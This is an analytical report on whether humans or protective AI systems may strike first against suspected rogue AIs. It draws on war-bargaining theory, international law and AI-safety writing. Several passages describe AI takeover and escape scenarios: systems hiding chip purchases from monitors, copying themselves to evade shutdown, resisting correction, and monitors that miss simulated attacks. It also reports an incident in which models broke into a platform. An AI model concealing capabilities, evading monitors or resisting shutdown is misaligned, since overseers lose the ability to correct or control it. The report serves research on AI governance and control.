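# Preventive and Preemptive Strikes by Protective AIs Against Suspected Rogue AI Systems

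## Protective AIs, suspected rogue systems and the two kinds of first strike

If people come to rely on AI systems to protect them from other AI systems, they will have to decide whether the protective AIs may act first against a system they only suspect. Suppose several powerful AI systems have each agreed to stay within a fixed limit on computing power, and in return humans guarantee that they may keep running. Another AI, which monitors the chip market for the humans, finds that a small cloud company has ordered far more hardware than its known customers could use, for delivery in six months. Some of the money seems to come from an account controlled by one of the capped systems. That system has never exceeded its limit or mentioned the order. It may be preparing to break the agreement, but someone else may have gained access to the account, or the company may simply be stocking up. May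 the monitoring AI, or the humans it works for, act against the system now?

Human–AI agreements, in which humans and AI systems make commitments to each other, remain a thought experiment, and the nearest detailed proposal would bind states instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would have governments cap the computing power used to train AI and track chips to verify the cap, though they see too little political will for it at present. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that bargains are hard to trust while one side keeps getting stronger, because that side will later gain by breaking them. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem, and Goldstein's remedy is to cap increases in AI capabilities. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability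 Asymmetry* (2026), a mathematical model of such bargains, adds that humans may not know how capable the AI has become. A secret chip order would create both problems, because it would let the AI grow stronger without humans knowing.

Courts could do little about it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a person that must answer for a breach, even if the people or companies behind the agent remain liable. Since compensation cannot undo every harm, the paper proposes contracts that use machine-checked proofs to block a forbidden act before it happens. Where such contracts worked, they would remove much of the question about striking first. But they could not control the chips in the example, which are in somebody else's building.

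A breach is an act that breaks the agreement, so a plan to break it is not yet a breach, and neither is the ability to do so. In the example, the breach would come when the system first ran on the extra chips, but whoever drafts the agreement can define the breach differently. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists among its "covered incidents" an AI's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring mechanism. If the computing agreement had a similar clause, hiding the order would be a breach, and humans who responded to it would be enforcing the agreement, although someone would still have to establish that the system had hidden the order.

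The term "rogue AI" has more than one meaning. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, uses it for a system responsible for a loss of control, in which AI operates outside human control and in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) uses it for any powerful and dangerous AI that tries to carry out harmful goals, including goals that a malicious human gave it. A suspected rogue AI is a system that people believe, but do not know, is acting or planning to act outside human control or against its agreement with humans. People can mistakenly treat a harmless system as a threat (a false positive) or a threatening system as harmless (a false negative).

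A protective AI acts for humans to detect and stop other AI systems that threaten them. Bengio argues for building such systems because people who face an enemy smarter than themselves will need help that is also smarter than themselves. He would entrust them to a network of independent laboratories. He concedes that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe, so the helper could go rogue too. Goldstein imagines police forces that AI systems pay for themselves, to protect ordinary AIs from rogue humans and rogue agents. He thinks these might grow until they could resist a small state. Unlike these police forces, a protective AI as defined here answers to humans, and part of the difficulty is making sure that it continues to.

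### Preemptive and preventive strikes

A preemptive strike is meant to stop an attack that the striker believes is about to begin. A preventive strike is meant to stop a threat that is not imminent but that the striker expects to grow or become harder to stop. The political scientist Jack Levy ties prevention to shifts in power. A state watches a rival rise, fears the terms it will have to accept afterwards, and concludes that fighting is, in the words of his *Preventive War*, "better now than later". The quarrel between the two matters less than the balance of strength. On his account, preemptors do not want war but feel that they have no choice, while preventers want a war in the short term to avoid a worse one later.

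Levy finds that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke a preventive response when the rival is about to cross some threshold. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, but a railway can also provide such a threshold. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because the Trans-Siberian line, once completed, would let Russia project far more power into East Asia. In the computing case, the chip delivery is the equivalent of the railway. If the protective AI cuts off the order during the six months before delivery, its strike is preventive. If the chips are running and the system has begun copying itself onto them in order to disable the monitors, a strike within that hour is preemptive. The difference is imminence, which means that an attack is so near that waiting would remove the chance to stop it. International lawyers have argued over this condition since the nineteenth century,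 usually with reference to the Caroline standard.

A computing cap somewhat blurs the line between preemption and prevention. Exceeding the cap harms nobody by itself; people fear it because of what the system might do with the extra power. Action just before the breach is therefore preemptive with respect to the breach but preventive with respect to the harm, and someone who defends it as "preemptive" may be relying on that word's better reputation. Prevention can also be pursued without a strike. Levy mentions building up arms and securing allies, and humans could likewise give their protective AIs more computing power and leave the suspect alone.

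Both kinds of first strike differ from punishment, which follows a breach and rests on a claim about the past that evidence can in principle settle. A first strike rests on a forecast, and if it succeeds, nobody will find out what the system would have done. The threat of punishment can also deter a breach. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect competent AI agents to refrain from harmful acts when a sanction would set back their goals on balance. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, by Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that a powerful rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. Humans can wait for a breach if the prospect of punishment restrains an AI, but waiting looks much worse if it does not, or if the breach would leave the AI too strong to punish. No one has yet been able to test either view on a system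 that powerful.

### What a strike can consist of

A strike is any forcible action against an AI system. Clear cases range from imposing a pause to destroying the system's copies and hardware, but measures milder than a pause belong on the same scale when someone imposes them. The table lists these actions from mildest to most severe.

| Action | In the computing-cap case | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
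| Closer inspection | Investigators read more of the system's logs, messages and payments | Yes |
| Throttling | The system runs more slowly or serves fewer users | Yes |
| Revoking credentials or computing power | It loses the accounts, passwords or chips it works with | Yes, apart from lost work |
| Pause with weights preserved | It stops running, and a stored copy stays intact | Yes, if its memory also survives |
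| Deletion of copies | Operators erase some or all of its copies | Only while one complete copy remains |
| Destruction of hardware | Someone wrecks the chips or the data center | No, though owners can buy new machines |
| Damage to shared infrastructure | Someone disables networks or power that many people use | Mostly no |

Engineers and legislators have already worked on the milder measures. The House bill would have the government consider requiring companies to be able to throttle a model's speed or computing allocation, restrict one of its capabilities, suspend it or shut it down, with each measure matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. Companies could use these measures on evidence of a credible risk, but the government could issue emergency orders only after an incident. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), MuleSoft,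 which Salesforce owns, sells a tool that blocks the credentials an agent needs, letting an operator halt anything from a single request to a whole company account. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid license, which would let an authority withdraw computing power remotely.

People can undo a pause if the suspicion proves wrong, but only if they have kept enough of the system. A company under an emergency order would have to preserve the system's telemetry and its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. This may not be enough for an agent that has worked for months. According to *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), what persists in such an agent is its identity, memory and code, which can move from one model or server to another. If operators restored the weights but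 lost the memory, they might bring back something other than the party that signed the agreement.

Pausing a suspected system can also do irreversible harm to others, even if the AI itself can be restarted. If a hospital or a power grid depends on the system, an hour's pause can be enough. The House bill would have regulators weigh the risk to critical infrastructure, and its list of measures includes moving the work to a backup system or an earlier version.

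The most extreme responses are mostly speculative, and Vermeer has examined them in most detail. He considers only an AI that has spread or is likely to spread around the world and that poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat, so his options are not meant for cases like a suspicious chip order. One option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and the walls of data centers might still shield much of the hardware. To other nuclear powers, the detonations would look exactly like a nuclear first strike. Another option is to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, the internet's address book, but a capable AI could get around this by using numerical addresses directly.

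Vermeer's third option, AI tools, comes closest to the most violent form of protective AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would spread from machine to machine, find the rogue system and erase it. It would need enough independence to beat a less constrained opponent while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. It would have the advantage of drawing on whole data centers while the rogue AI scavenged for computing power. Vermeer judges AI tools relatively more likely to work than the other two options but still calls them highly speculative.

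With such a wide range of actions, a single answer to "may we strike?" is unlikely to be right. Each action has its own evidence threshold, the probability of a coming breach above which that action is justified. Reading a system's payment records on a hunch is easy to defend, but erasing its last copy requires stronger evidence.

### An AI as a target

A protective AI may not know even roughly where a suspected rogue system is, or be able to tell it from other AIs, as armies can with their enemies. Arbel and colleagues point out that AIs have no bodies, that they can copy, split, merge and vanish, and that even one conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world. They distinguish the problem of connecting an AI's act to the human responsible for it from the problem of telling the AIs themselves apart, as agents with stable goals, so that a sanction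 applies to the one that misbehaved. The protective AI in the example faces both problems. The account may lead to a person who gave the order. If it leads to the capped system, that system may be running as hundreds of copies, some with no knowledge of the purchase. Stopping one copy could leave the plan intact, but stopping all of them would also stop copies that had no part in it.

Strong AI systems run across many computers, so, as Axios notes, there is no single machine to shut off. Some of those computers may belong to people who don't know what is running on them, and even a first strike on rented servers damages a bystander's property. Human armies have sometimes kept wars limited by sparing cities and civilians or by respecting a border. Goldstein doubts that AIs and humans could coordinate on such limits, because an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory to spare in return.

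Other features of an AI make restraint easier. If an AI runs on accessible machines, it is roughly possible to pause it for a week, look through its plans and restart it unharmed. A general cannot do this to a foreign army, so the theory of war probably overstates the harm of a mistaken first strike when the strike is only a pause. But inspection has limits. Axios reported that when Anthropic tested the automated monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, the monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

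### The nearest existing systems

No standing protective AI exists either. The closest thing is the monitoring that AI companies run on their own models. After its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible and connected its monitors to automatic alerts. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most severe kind is false. If they cannot, they must pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether the alert is correct. But a pause is a mild sanction, humans impose it, and the company owns both the monitor and the model, so no agreement prevents it from acting. OpenAI's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would remove the human review.

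Anyone arguing about the computing case must therefore draw on the theory of war, on law and on systems much weaker than the ones at issue. They must also choose among three answers. The first is to strike early by stopping the chip order now, while the system is still weak enough to stop. The second is stricter. It permits a strike only when an attack is imminent, and uses the six months before delivery to investigate and to ask the system what the order is for. The strictest is never to strike first, and to use those months to prepare a response to a breach that may not come.

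## The case for striking before an agreement is broken

The case for stopping the chip order now rests on what the capped system could do once the chips arrive, and it holds even if the system means no harm today. At present humans could shut the system down with little trouble, so it has strong reason to respect the cap. In a year it might be strong enough to resist a shutdown and demand a better agreement. This is the commitment problem, and even a sincere promise does not solve it. On this view humans should act while a strike is still easy and likely to work, because later they could only hope for restraint from a stronger party.

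Political scientists have a simple model of this reasoning. James Fearon set out the basic version in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) how a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose that humans and an AI dispute something worth 1, such as control over a large stock of computing power. If they fight, the winner takes all. Humans win with probability p, and fighting costs them cH and the AI cA, whoever wins. War is then worth p − cH to humans and 1 − p − cA to the AI. Any peaceful split that gives humans between p − cH and p + cA is at least as good as war for both sides. The width of this range is cH + cA, so if war has any cost, some peaceful split is better than war for both sides.

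A shift in power can spoil every such bargain. Let p1 be humans' chance of winning today and p2 their chance after the AI has grown, and suppose that a war today would settle the matter for good. Fighting now gives humans p1 − cH. If they wait, the most they can hope for is p2 + cA, because the AI would rather fight than leave them more. Fighting now beats any later bargain when p1 − cH > p2 + cA, which rearranges to:

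p1 − p2 > cH + cA

In words, the fall in humans' chance of winning must exceed both sides' costs of conflict. The table shows the calculation for a fall from 0.9 to 0.5, with costs of 0.1 for each side.

| | Today | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Humans' chance of winning | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| What war is worth to humans | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| What war is worth to the AI | 0 | 0.4 |
| Human shares that both sides prefer to war | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

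The fall of 0.4 is larger than the combined costs of 0.2, so humans do better to fight. The AI would willingly promise them 0.85 forever, since a war today would leave it with nothing. But after the shift, it could get 0.4 by fighting and only 0.15 by keeping the deal. Both sides can foresee that the AI would then have reason to break the deal, so they fight now and destroy a fifth of what they were fighting over.

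### What the simple version leaves out

Most of the omissions favor waiting. One is the value of peace while it lasts. Suppose that the period before the shift accounts for a fraction w of everything at stake, and that the AI, being weak, lets humans have all of that fraction. Waiting is then worth w + 0.6(1 − w), which reaches 0.8 when w is one half. The six months before a chip delivery are a much smaller share of the future, so this correction alone would not change the answer. But humans who attack an AI also lose the research and services it provides. Including that loss in cH could make cH much larger than 0.1.

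Humans may also doubt that power will shift at all. If it shifts with probability q, and humans could get the best bargain available at today's odds if it doesn't, the condition becomes q(p1 − p2) > cH + cA. In the example, this holds only if humans think the shift is more likely than not.

The inequality's most serious omission is the AI's intentions. It treats every AI that could take more as one that would. To correct this, q must be the probability that the AI will both grow stronger and use its strength against humans, which may be far lower than the probability of growth alone. The value of q that justifies a pause must be calculated separately from the value that justifies a deletion, because the losses they cause differ so much.

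Mild measures are also appealing because they do less harm to both sides. If a strike were only a pause that reduced each side's payoff by 0.01, a fall of three percentage points would satisfy the inequality. But a pause wouldn't resolve anything permanently, so humans would have to use the time to find out what the system was doing, or else keep pausing it. A three-point threshold would also apply to almost any AI that received a decent upgrade.

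### Why humans and AIs may fail to strike a bargain

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI with broadly human capabilities. He leaves out much weaker systems, which pose little threat, and vastly stronger ones, which would have no need to bargain with people. He expects information failures, power shifts and missing focal points to be unusually active causes of war between people and the systems he considers.

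An information failure occurs when the two sides disagree about who would win. Goldstein argues that AI test scores do not translate into a chance of victory and that there has been no earlier war between AIs and humans to learn from. This uncertainty is harmful only if the two sides reach different estimates. They may do so because AIs and humans may analyze the same evidence differently, each has reason to bluff, and people who assume that AIs will always be docile may put their own chance of winning at 1. Such disagreement can rule out a bargain even when the balance of power is not shifting. Suppose humans put their chance of winning at 0.9, the AI puts its own at 0.4, and war has costs of 0.1 for each side. Humans then insist on at least 0.8 of what is at stake and the AI on at least 0.3, for a total of 1.1 when there is only 1 to divide.

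This is a poor reason to start a war, though it explains how one might start. Humans who cannot tell how strong an AI is also cannot know that their chance of winning today is 0.9. The side that overrates itself is also most likely to believe it has found a good moment to strike.

The preventive case depends much more on power shifts, and Goldstein gives several reasons to expect them. AI capabilities rise fairly predictably with data and computing power, and some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI can also help build better AI, which might in turn speed up further improvement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages of this process may already be visible in coding agents' role in AI engineering.

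Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational parties may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift in power. The inequality helps to show why. If humans' chance falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in eight equal steps, each step lowers it by only 0.05, too little to justify the 0.2 lost by going to war. A sudden leap doesn't allow for such small adjustments. But even in a gradual shift, humans would keep the peace by conceding a little each time, and could eventually give up most of what they had. A defender of early strikes can reasonably reply that this is the outcome to prevent.

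Some agreements themselves shift power between the parties. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would gain a decisive advantage, so the parties could not simply split it. Similarly, an AI becomes weaker by accepting an off switch. A limited right to self-improvement makes it stronger and lets it ask for more next time. A computing cap is easier to agree on because it keeps the balance of power roughly as it is, but every later request to raise the cap would raise the same problem.

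How far a war would spread depends partly on focal points, which are lines that stand out to both sides, such as a coast or the use of gas, and let each expect the other to stop there. Goldstein compares the choice between limited and total war to a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. In his example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. He counts the lack of focal points among the causes of war, but in the inequality it is a reason for caution. If a small strike could turn into total war, cH and cA both rise, and it takes a larger expected shift to justify the strike.

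Goldstein recommends remedies other than a first strike. To reduce information failures, he recommends better tests of capability, research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and war games. To limit power shifts, he would supplement the cap on capabilities with limits on using AI to improve AI. Humans might supply focal points by giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, or by publishing a list that treats each human city as equivalent to a particular computing cluster. He also suggests property and contract rights, so that both sides profit from trade, and a place for AIs in democratic institutions. The best argument for using his analysis to support a strike is that many of these remedies would take years, but this applies only where the danger would arrive before the remedies.

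### Speed, copies and deterrence

Some arguments for striking early have no close parallel between states. One is that an AI's first attack might leave nobody able to respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how an escaped AI might take over robots in factories and homes, use them to spread engineered diseases, and then rebuild the world's infrastructure at its own pace. The paper offers this as one simplified scenario, which relies on better robots than exist today. Its more general point is that humans may have only one chance, because if they lose control of AIs that are designing their own successors, they cannot go back to a safer version.

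In the bargaining model, a final attack means that p2 is close to zero. If p2 is 0.1, the fall from 0.9 is 0.8, and the inequality favors war at a probability of one in four rather than one in two. This lower threshold should also worry humans because, if their estimates are right, up to three in four of the systems they attack at that threshold would have done nothing wrong.

An AI that can copy itself could quickly end the opportunity to strike. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine a system that spreads across scattered data centers and pays for them with stolen money, much as North Korea has funded some of its ambitions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligent AI could send its source code, with instructions for using it, to foreign governments with little to lose. They conclude that humans could stop such an AI only before it became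 superintelligent. This is a strong argument about timing, but the possibility of copying also lowers the odds that a strike would succeed. If the system may already have copied itself, p1 is not 0.9, and an attack on the known copies would warn the others. To be sure of destroying every copy, humans would have to strike before the first one left, when they would have the least evidence that the system was going to spread.

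Generous and colleagues explain why the threat of punishment might not restrain a rogue AI while humans wait. They argue that deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behavior to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled, self-preserving AI is unlikely to do this. Once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may lose their effect.

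The suggestion that an AI would ignore threats is hard to reconcile with the rest of the preventive case. The bargaining model assumes an AI that weighs costs, and a self-preserving system has something to lose. A system that accepted a cap in return for continued operation also at least appears to respond to incentives. The suggestion is more plausible for an AI that never made an agreement. It is easier to believe that an AI could become too strong to punish, but the inequality already accounts for this as a power shift. Generous and colleagues do not conclude that humans should strike first. They recommend closer monitoring, the study of rogue AI on a machine cut off from all networks, more secrecy about defensive methods so that AIs do not learn them in training, and response teams with resources already in place.

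Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which humans fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects humans to shut it down. Each side then has a reason to move first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. Someone who favors early action can treat this as another reason to hurry, but a known policy of early strikes would also give the AI more to fear.

### Doctrines for rival states

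The closest developed doctrines concern states that attack rival states' AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues call theirs Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because both would perish. They expect a state to see a rival's race for superintelligence as a threat to its survival, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it controlled the result and would endanger everyone if it didn't. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project before completion, starting with espionage and escalating to covert tampering with training runs, then to open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and only then to bombing. They argue that no government will make a serious attempt at superintelligence, since every government can foresee this response.

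Hendrycks and colleagues consider the threat of sabotage credible because nobody can yet defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, which would give saboteurs several more years to act. To keep sabotage from growing into war, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments state in advance how they would escalate, place data centers far from cities and accept inspections. AIs might carry out some of these inspections and report only whether a site complied, to avoid leaking secrets. Although these AI inspectors would not carry out strikes, they are the closest thing in the doctrine to protective AIs.

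In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) work through three scenarios and find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is relatively more likely to attack preventively to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent someone else's. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same result. Its main variables, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, are the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker stands to lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever develops advanced AI first.

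These variables match the inequality fairly well. The expected shift is p1 − p2, and the effectiveness of an attack helps to determine p1. The belief that conflict is inevitable adds a judgment about intentions, which the inequality lacks. The finding about monopolies is uncomfortable for anyone who plans to rely on protective AIs, because humans who had the only strong ones would also hold a monopoly. If the finding also applies beyond states, those humans would be tempted to strike any system that began to catch up, including one that had kept its agreement.

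Rendall and colleagues also doubt that states would go to war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the authors find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Still, they think leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, just as the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

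A mistaken strike may do far less harm when a protective AI targets a rogue AI in a domestic data center rather than a foreign project, because no government would retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the data center is abroad, the strike also hits the host state, and the dangers of the interstate doctrine apply again. A rogue AI may also be harder to find than a national project, which needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware at sites that satellites can see.

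Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND object to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction on the grounds that a state loses its program whether it gives in or suffers the attack, so it may as well carry on. A capped AI, by contrast, keeps running if it complies and loses everything if humans destroy it. A threat could therefore influence it more than it would influence a state, but only if the AI believes compliance will keep it safe, and strikes on mere suspicion would weaken that belief.

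### Unclear red lines and doubtful detection

Critics of the interstate doctrine have focused on whether anyone could tell when to act. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the doctrine into three claims and assigns a probability to each. He estimates a 70 percent chance that China expects it would lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold. The figures are one researcher's judgments, but they show how a doctrine can seem plausible at each step and still probably fail.

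Delaney's objection about red lines applies directly to AIs. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, whereas a state can add computing power so gradually that no single addition seems worth a war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify an attack. He also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In his view, rivals who relied on such threats would become almost paranoid about each other and misread what they saw. He proposes instead that both countries promise not to attack, keep up in AI development, and make their societies and data centers more resilient.

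Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that the doctrine does have a red line: fully automated AI research, in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation without people. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. If other communication fails, early and limited sabotage can signal to a rival that it has gone too far.

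Hendrycks and Khoja address the objection that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could detect it and respond. They reply that most projections put the time at months to years. They also argue that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that it would drive states toward early attacks with or without their doctrine. This fairly answers the charge that their doctrine created the problem, but it does not give states better information. And if there are months or years to respond, much of what Hendrycks and Khoja call preemption is really prevention.

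A human–AI agreement could set a clearer red line if its limit were a number. But a preventive strike comes before the system has exceeded that limit, so it has to be based on an earlier sign, such as a secret order for chips. If the agreement also banned concealment, the secret order would itself be a breach. Although Hendrycks and Khoja value ambiguity in dealings between states, it would be harmful here, because an AI that wants to comply has to know which actions would bring an attack.

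### If humans can cap growth and verify the cap

The main objection to the preventive case is that humans could prevent the power shift without attacking the AI. A cap on the AI's growth can remove the reason for war even if it allows some growth and is only moderately reliable. In a toy example where war costs each side 0.1 and humans start with a 0.9 chance of winning, the cap only has to keep that chance from falling below 0.7, because a drop of 0.2 or less gives humans no reason to fight. If successful cheating would reduce their chance to 0.5, inspectors have to keep the probability of such cheating at or below one half. If it would reduce their chance to 0.1, the limit is one quarter.

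Patell and Guest (2026) make a similar point in *Demonstrating Restraint* about how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its AI. The rivals are unsure whether AI will bring overwhelming power and whether the United States would use it against them, so some added confidence might be enough to keep them from attacking. But promises face two problems. A penalty that seems heavy today may look trivial to a party that has become far richer and stronger, and the party's aims may change once dominance comes within reach. The second problem takes an unusual form with an AI, because new training could alter its goals. Patell and Guest therefore consider steps that would make the feared act difficult or impossible, as well as steps that would penalize it. For an AI, a limit built into the chips would be a step of the first kind.

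Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which states do best by cooperating if each can rely on the other, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by cheating whatever the other does. If relations between humans and a capped AI are also a trust dilemma, good inspection may be all they need. If the AI would cheat even when it could trust the humans, they need a cap that it cannot escape.

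Defenders of early action can reply that a cap on computing power may not cap capability. Limiting chips is sensible, since Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to build AI models and their performance on standard tests. But Delaney expects large gains from better algorithms as well as from more chips, so a system might grow much stronger without exceeding its allowance. Inspectors would then have to measure what it can do, which Goldstein considers one of the hardest tasks of all. A weaker reply is that caps need force behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development because, without verification and the threat of force, some states would break it. That supports threatening violators, but not striking a system that has violated nothing.

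Humans can respond to the suspicious chip order by blocking the delivery and leaving the system running, which is much milder than destroying it. If that works, their chance of winning a war stays at 0.9. A war at those odds is worth 0.8 to them, so any bargain they would accept gives them at least that much. The inequality therefore does not support erasing the system as long as blocking the chips is enough. It would support a harsher response only if the AI had other ways to grow that humans could neither see nor block, and the chip order alone is not evidence of that.

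## The case for striking only when an attack is imminent

Someone who finds the preventive case too permissive can still accept some first strikes. On the middle view, humans and their protective AIs may strike a system that has kept its agreement so far, but only when its attack is about to begin. Lawyers and philosophers developed this rule for states, and most start from a British raid on an American steamboat.

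### The Caroline

In December 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada were holding Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River, and the steamboat Caroline was bringing them men and supplies from the American shore. On the night of December 29 a British party crossed the river, boarded the boat at its dock in New York, set fire to it and sent it drifting toward Niagara Falls. At least one American, Amos Durfee, died. Forcese recounts in *Impasse* that the British later produced a sworn statement from a captured American, who said that the boat belonged to the rebels and that its crew expected to ferry more men to the island the next day.

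The United States called the raid a breach of its sovereignty and, according to *The case of Alexander McLeod*, demanded redress in May 1838. In 1841 Secretary of State Daniel Webster said Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that its men had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted this principle in 1842 but argued that the raid met it. He also regretted that nobody had apologized sooner.

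The Caroline raid itself probably did not meet Webster's standard, since the British had time to plan and could have tried to stop the boat on their own side of the river. The lawyers Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, cite critics who deny that the case concerns anticipation at all. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, reports the political scientist Michael Doyle's view that virtually no use of force in history has met the standard. Even so, the tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo cited it after the Second World War, and lawyers still draw from it the requirements that force be necessary and proportionate to the attack it is meant to stop.

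Webster's standard clearly forbids a strike on the capped AI when the monitor first finds the chip order. Six months leave plenty of time to deliberate, and the humans have a choice of means, such as asking the cloud company to hold the chips until it explains who they are for. If the chips were running and the system was minutes from disabling the monitors, the standard would allow a strike on the copies taking part. It would not allow erasing every copy in the world if cutting the power to one building would stop the attack.

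The phrase "no moment for deliberation" is harder to apply to machines. A protective AI can weigh many options in a second, so on a literal reading it would almost always have had time to deliberate. It makes more sense to ask whether the humans with authority to decide still have time, and whether a milder measure could still work.

### The dispute over Article 51

The UN Charter of 1945 prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other. Article 51 makes an exception for the "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have argued ever since about whether a state must wait to be attacked before using force. They also use the term "pre-emptive" differently. Deeks reserves it for cases between an imminent attack and a distant threat, while Grimal and Pollard apply it to threats that are not imminent, which count as preventive cases in this report.

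On the strictest reading, a state has no right of self-defense until an attack has occurred. Defenders of this reading, including Ian Brownlie and Louis Henkin, want a clear rule and want states to take their fears to the UN Security Council. They also worry that if states may strike in anticipation of an attack, each will try to strike before the other does. But even Brownlie concedes that a state may sometimes use force against an operation that has not yet become an attack.

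The rival reading relies on the word "inherent". If the Charter preserved a right that already existed, it preserved the Caroline standard too. Supporters often cite Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which drew little criticism at the UN. In 2004, a panel advising the UN Secretary-General agreed that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. It thought that a state with good evidence of a more distant threat should ask the Security Council for permission. In 2015, Deeks described both the strictest reading and the claim that states may act preventively on their own as minority views.

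The best argument for the majority view is that waiting gives the defender better evidence. The legal scholar Matthew Waxman, whom Deeks quotes, points out that a defender who has to wait until a specific attack is about to occur will probably try other means first, and is less likely to make a mistake because an adversary's real intentions tend to show as the attack approaches. In the computing case, the system might cancel the order, explain it or report that someone had stolen access to its account, or it might start writing software to disable the monitors. The humans would learn far more from any of these than from the order.

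Article 51 does not govern dealings with a capped AI, which is not a state. If humans applied its strictest reading anyway, a breach of the cap would not by itself permit a strike in self-defense. The International Court of Justice has held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, and a system that runs on too many chips has not attacked anyone. Humans would need a separate right to enforce the cap, and the agreement would have to grant it.

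### Walzer's test and Luban's warning

The philosopher Michael Walzer thought Webster's standard too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he proposed that a state may strike first when it faces a sufficient threat, even if the attack is not moments away. He considered a threat sufficient when an enemy clearly intends to injure the state, when its active preparations make that intent a real danger, and when waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly increases the risk. In *Just Strike*, a guide for military commanders, Huntsman bases his three conditions on Walzer's and holds that imminence can determine whether a lethal strike is morally justified.

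Walzer's test requires three kinds of evidence, and the chip order provides at most one. It may be active preparation, but nobody has shown that the system means to hurt anyone, and waiting a week to investigate adds little risk. However, Walzer did not treat an ordinary arms buildup as a threat unless it violated a limit that the parties had agreed on, formally or tacitly. A computing cap is such a limit, so an order for chips beyond the cap is more alarming than the same order from an AI that had promised nothing, though it still does not show an intent to injure.

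In *Preventive War*, the philosopher of law David Luban (2004) grants that fighting now may sometimes be better than fighting later. But he judges a moral rule by what would happen if most states generally followed it, and he expects a general permission for preventive war to produce far too many wars.

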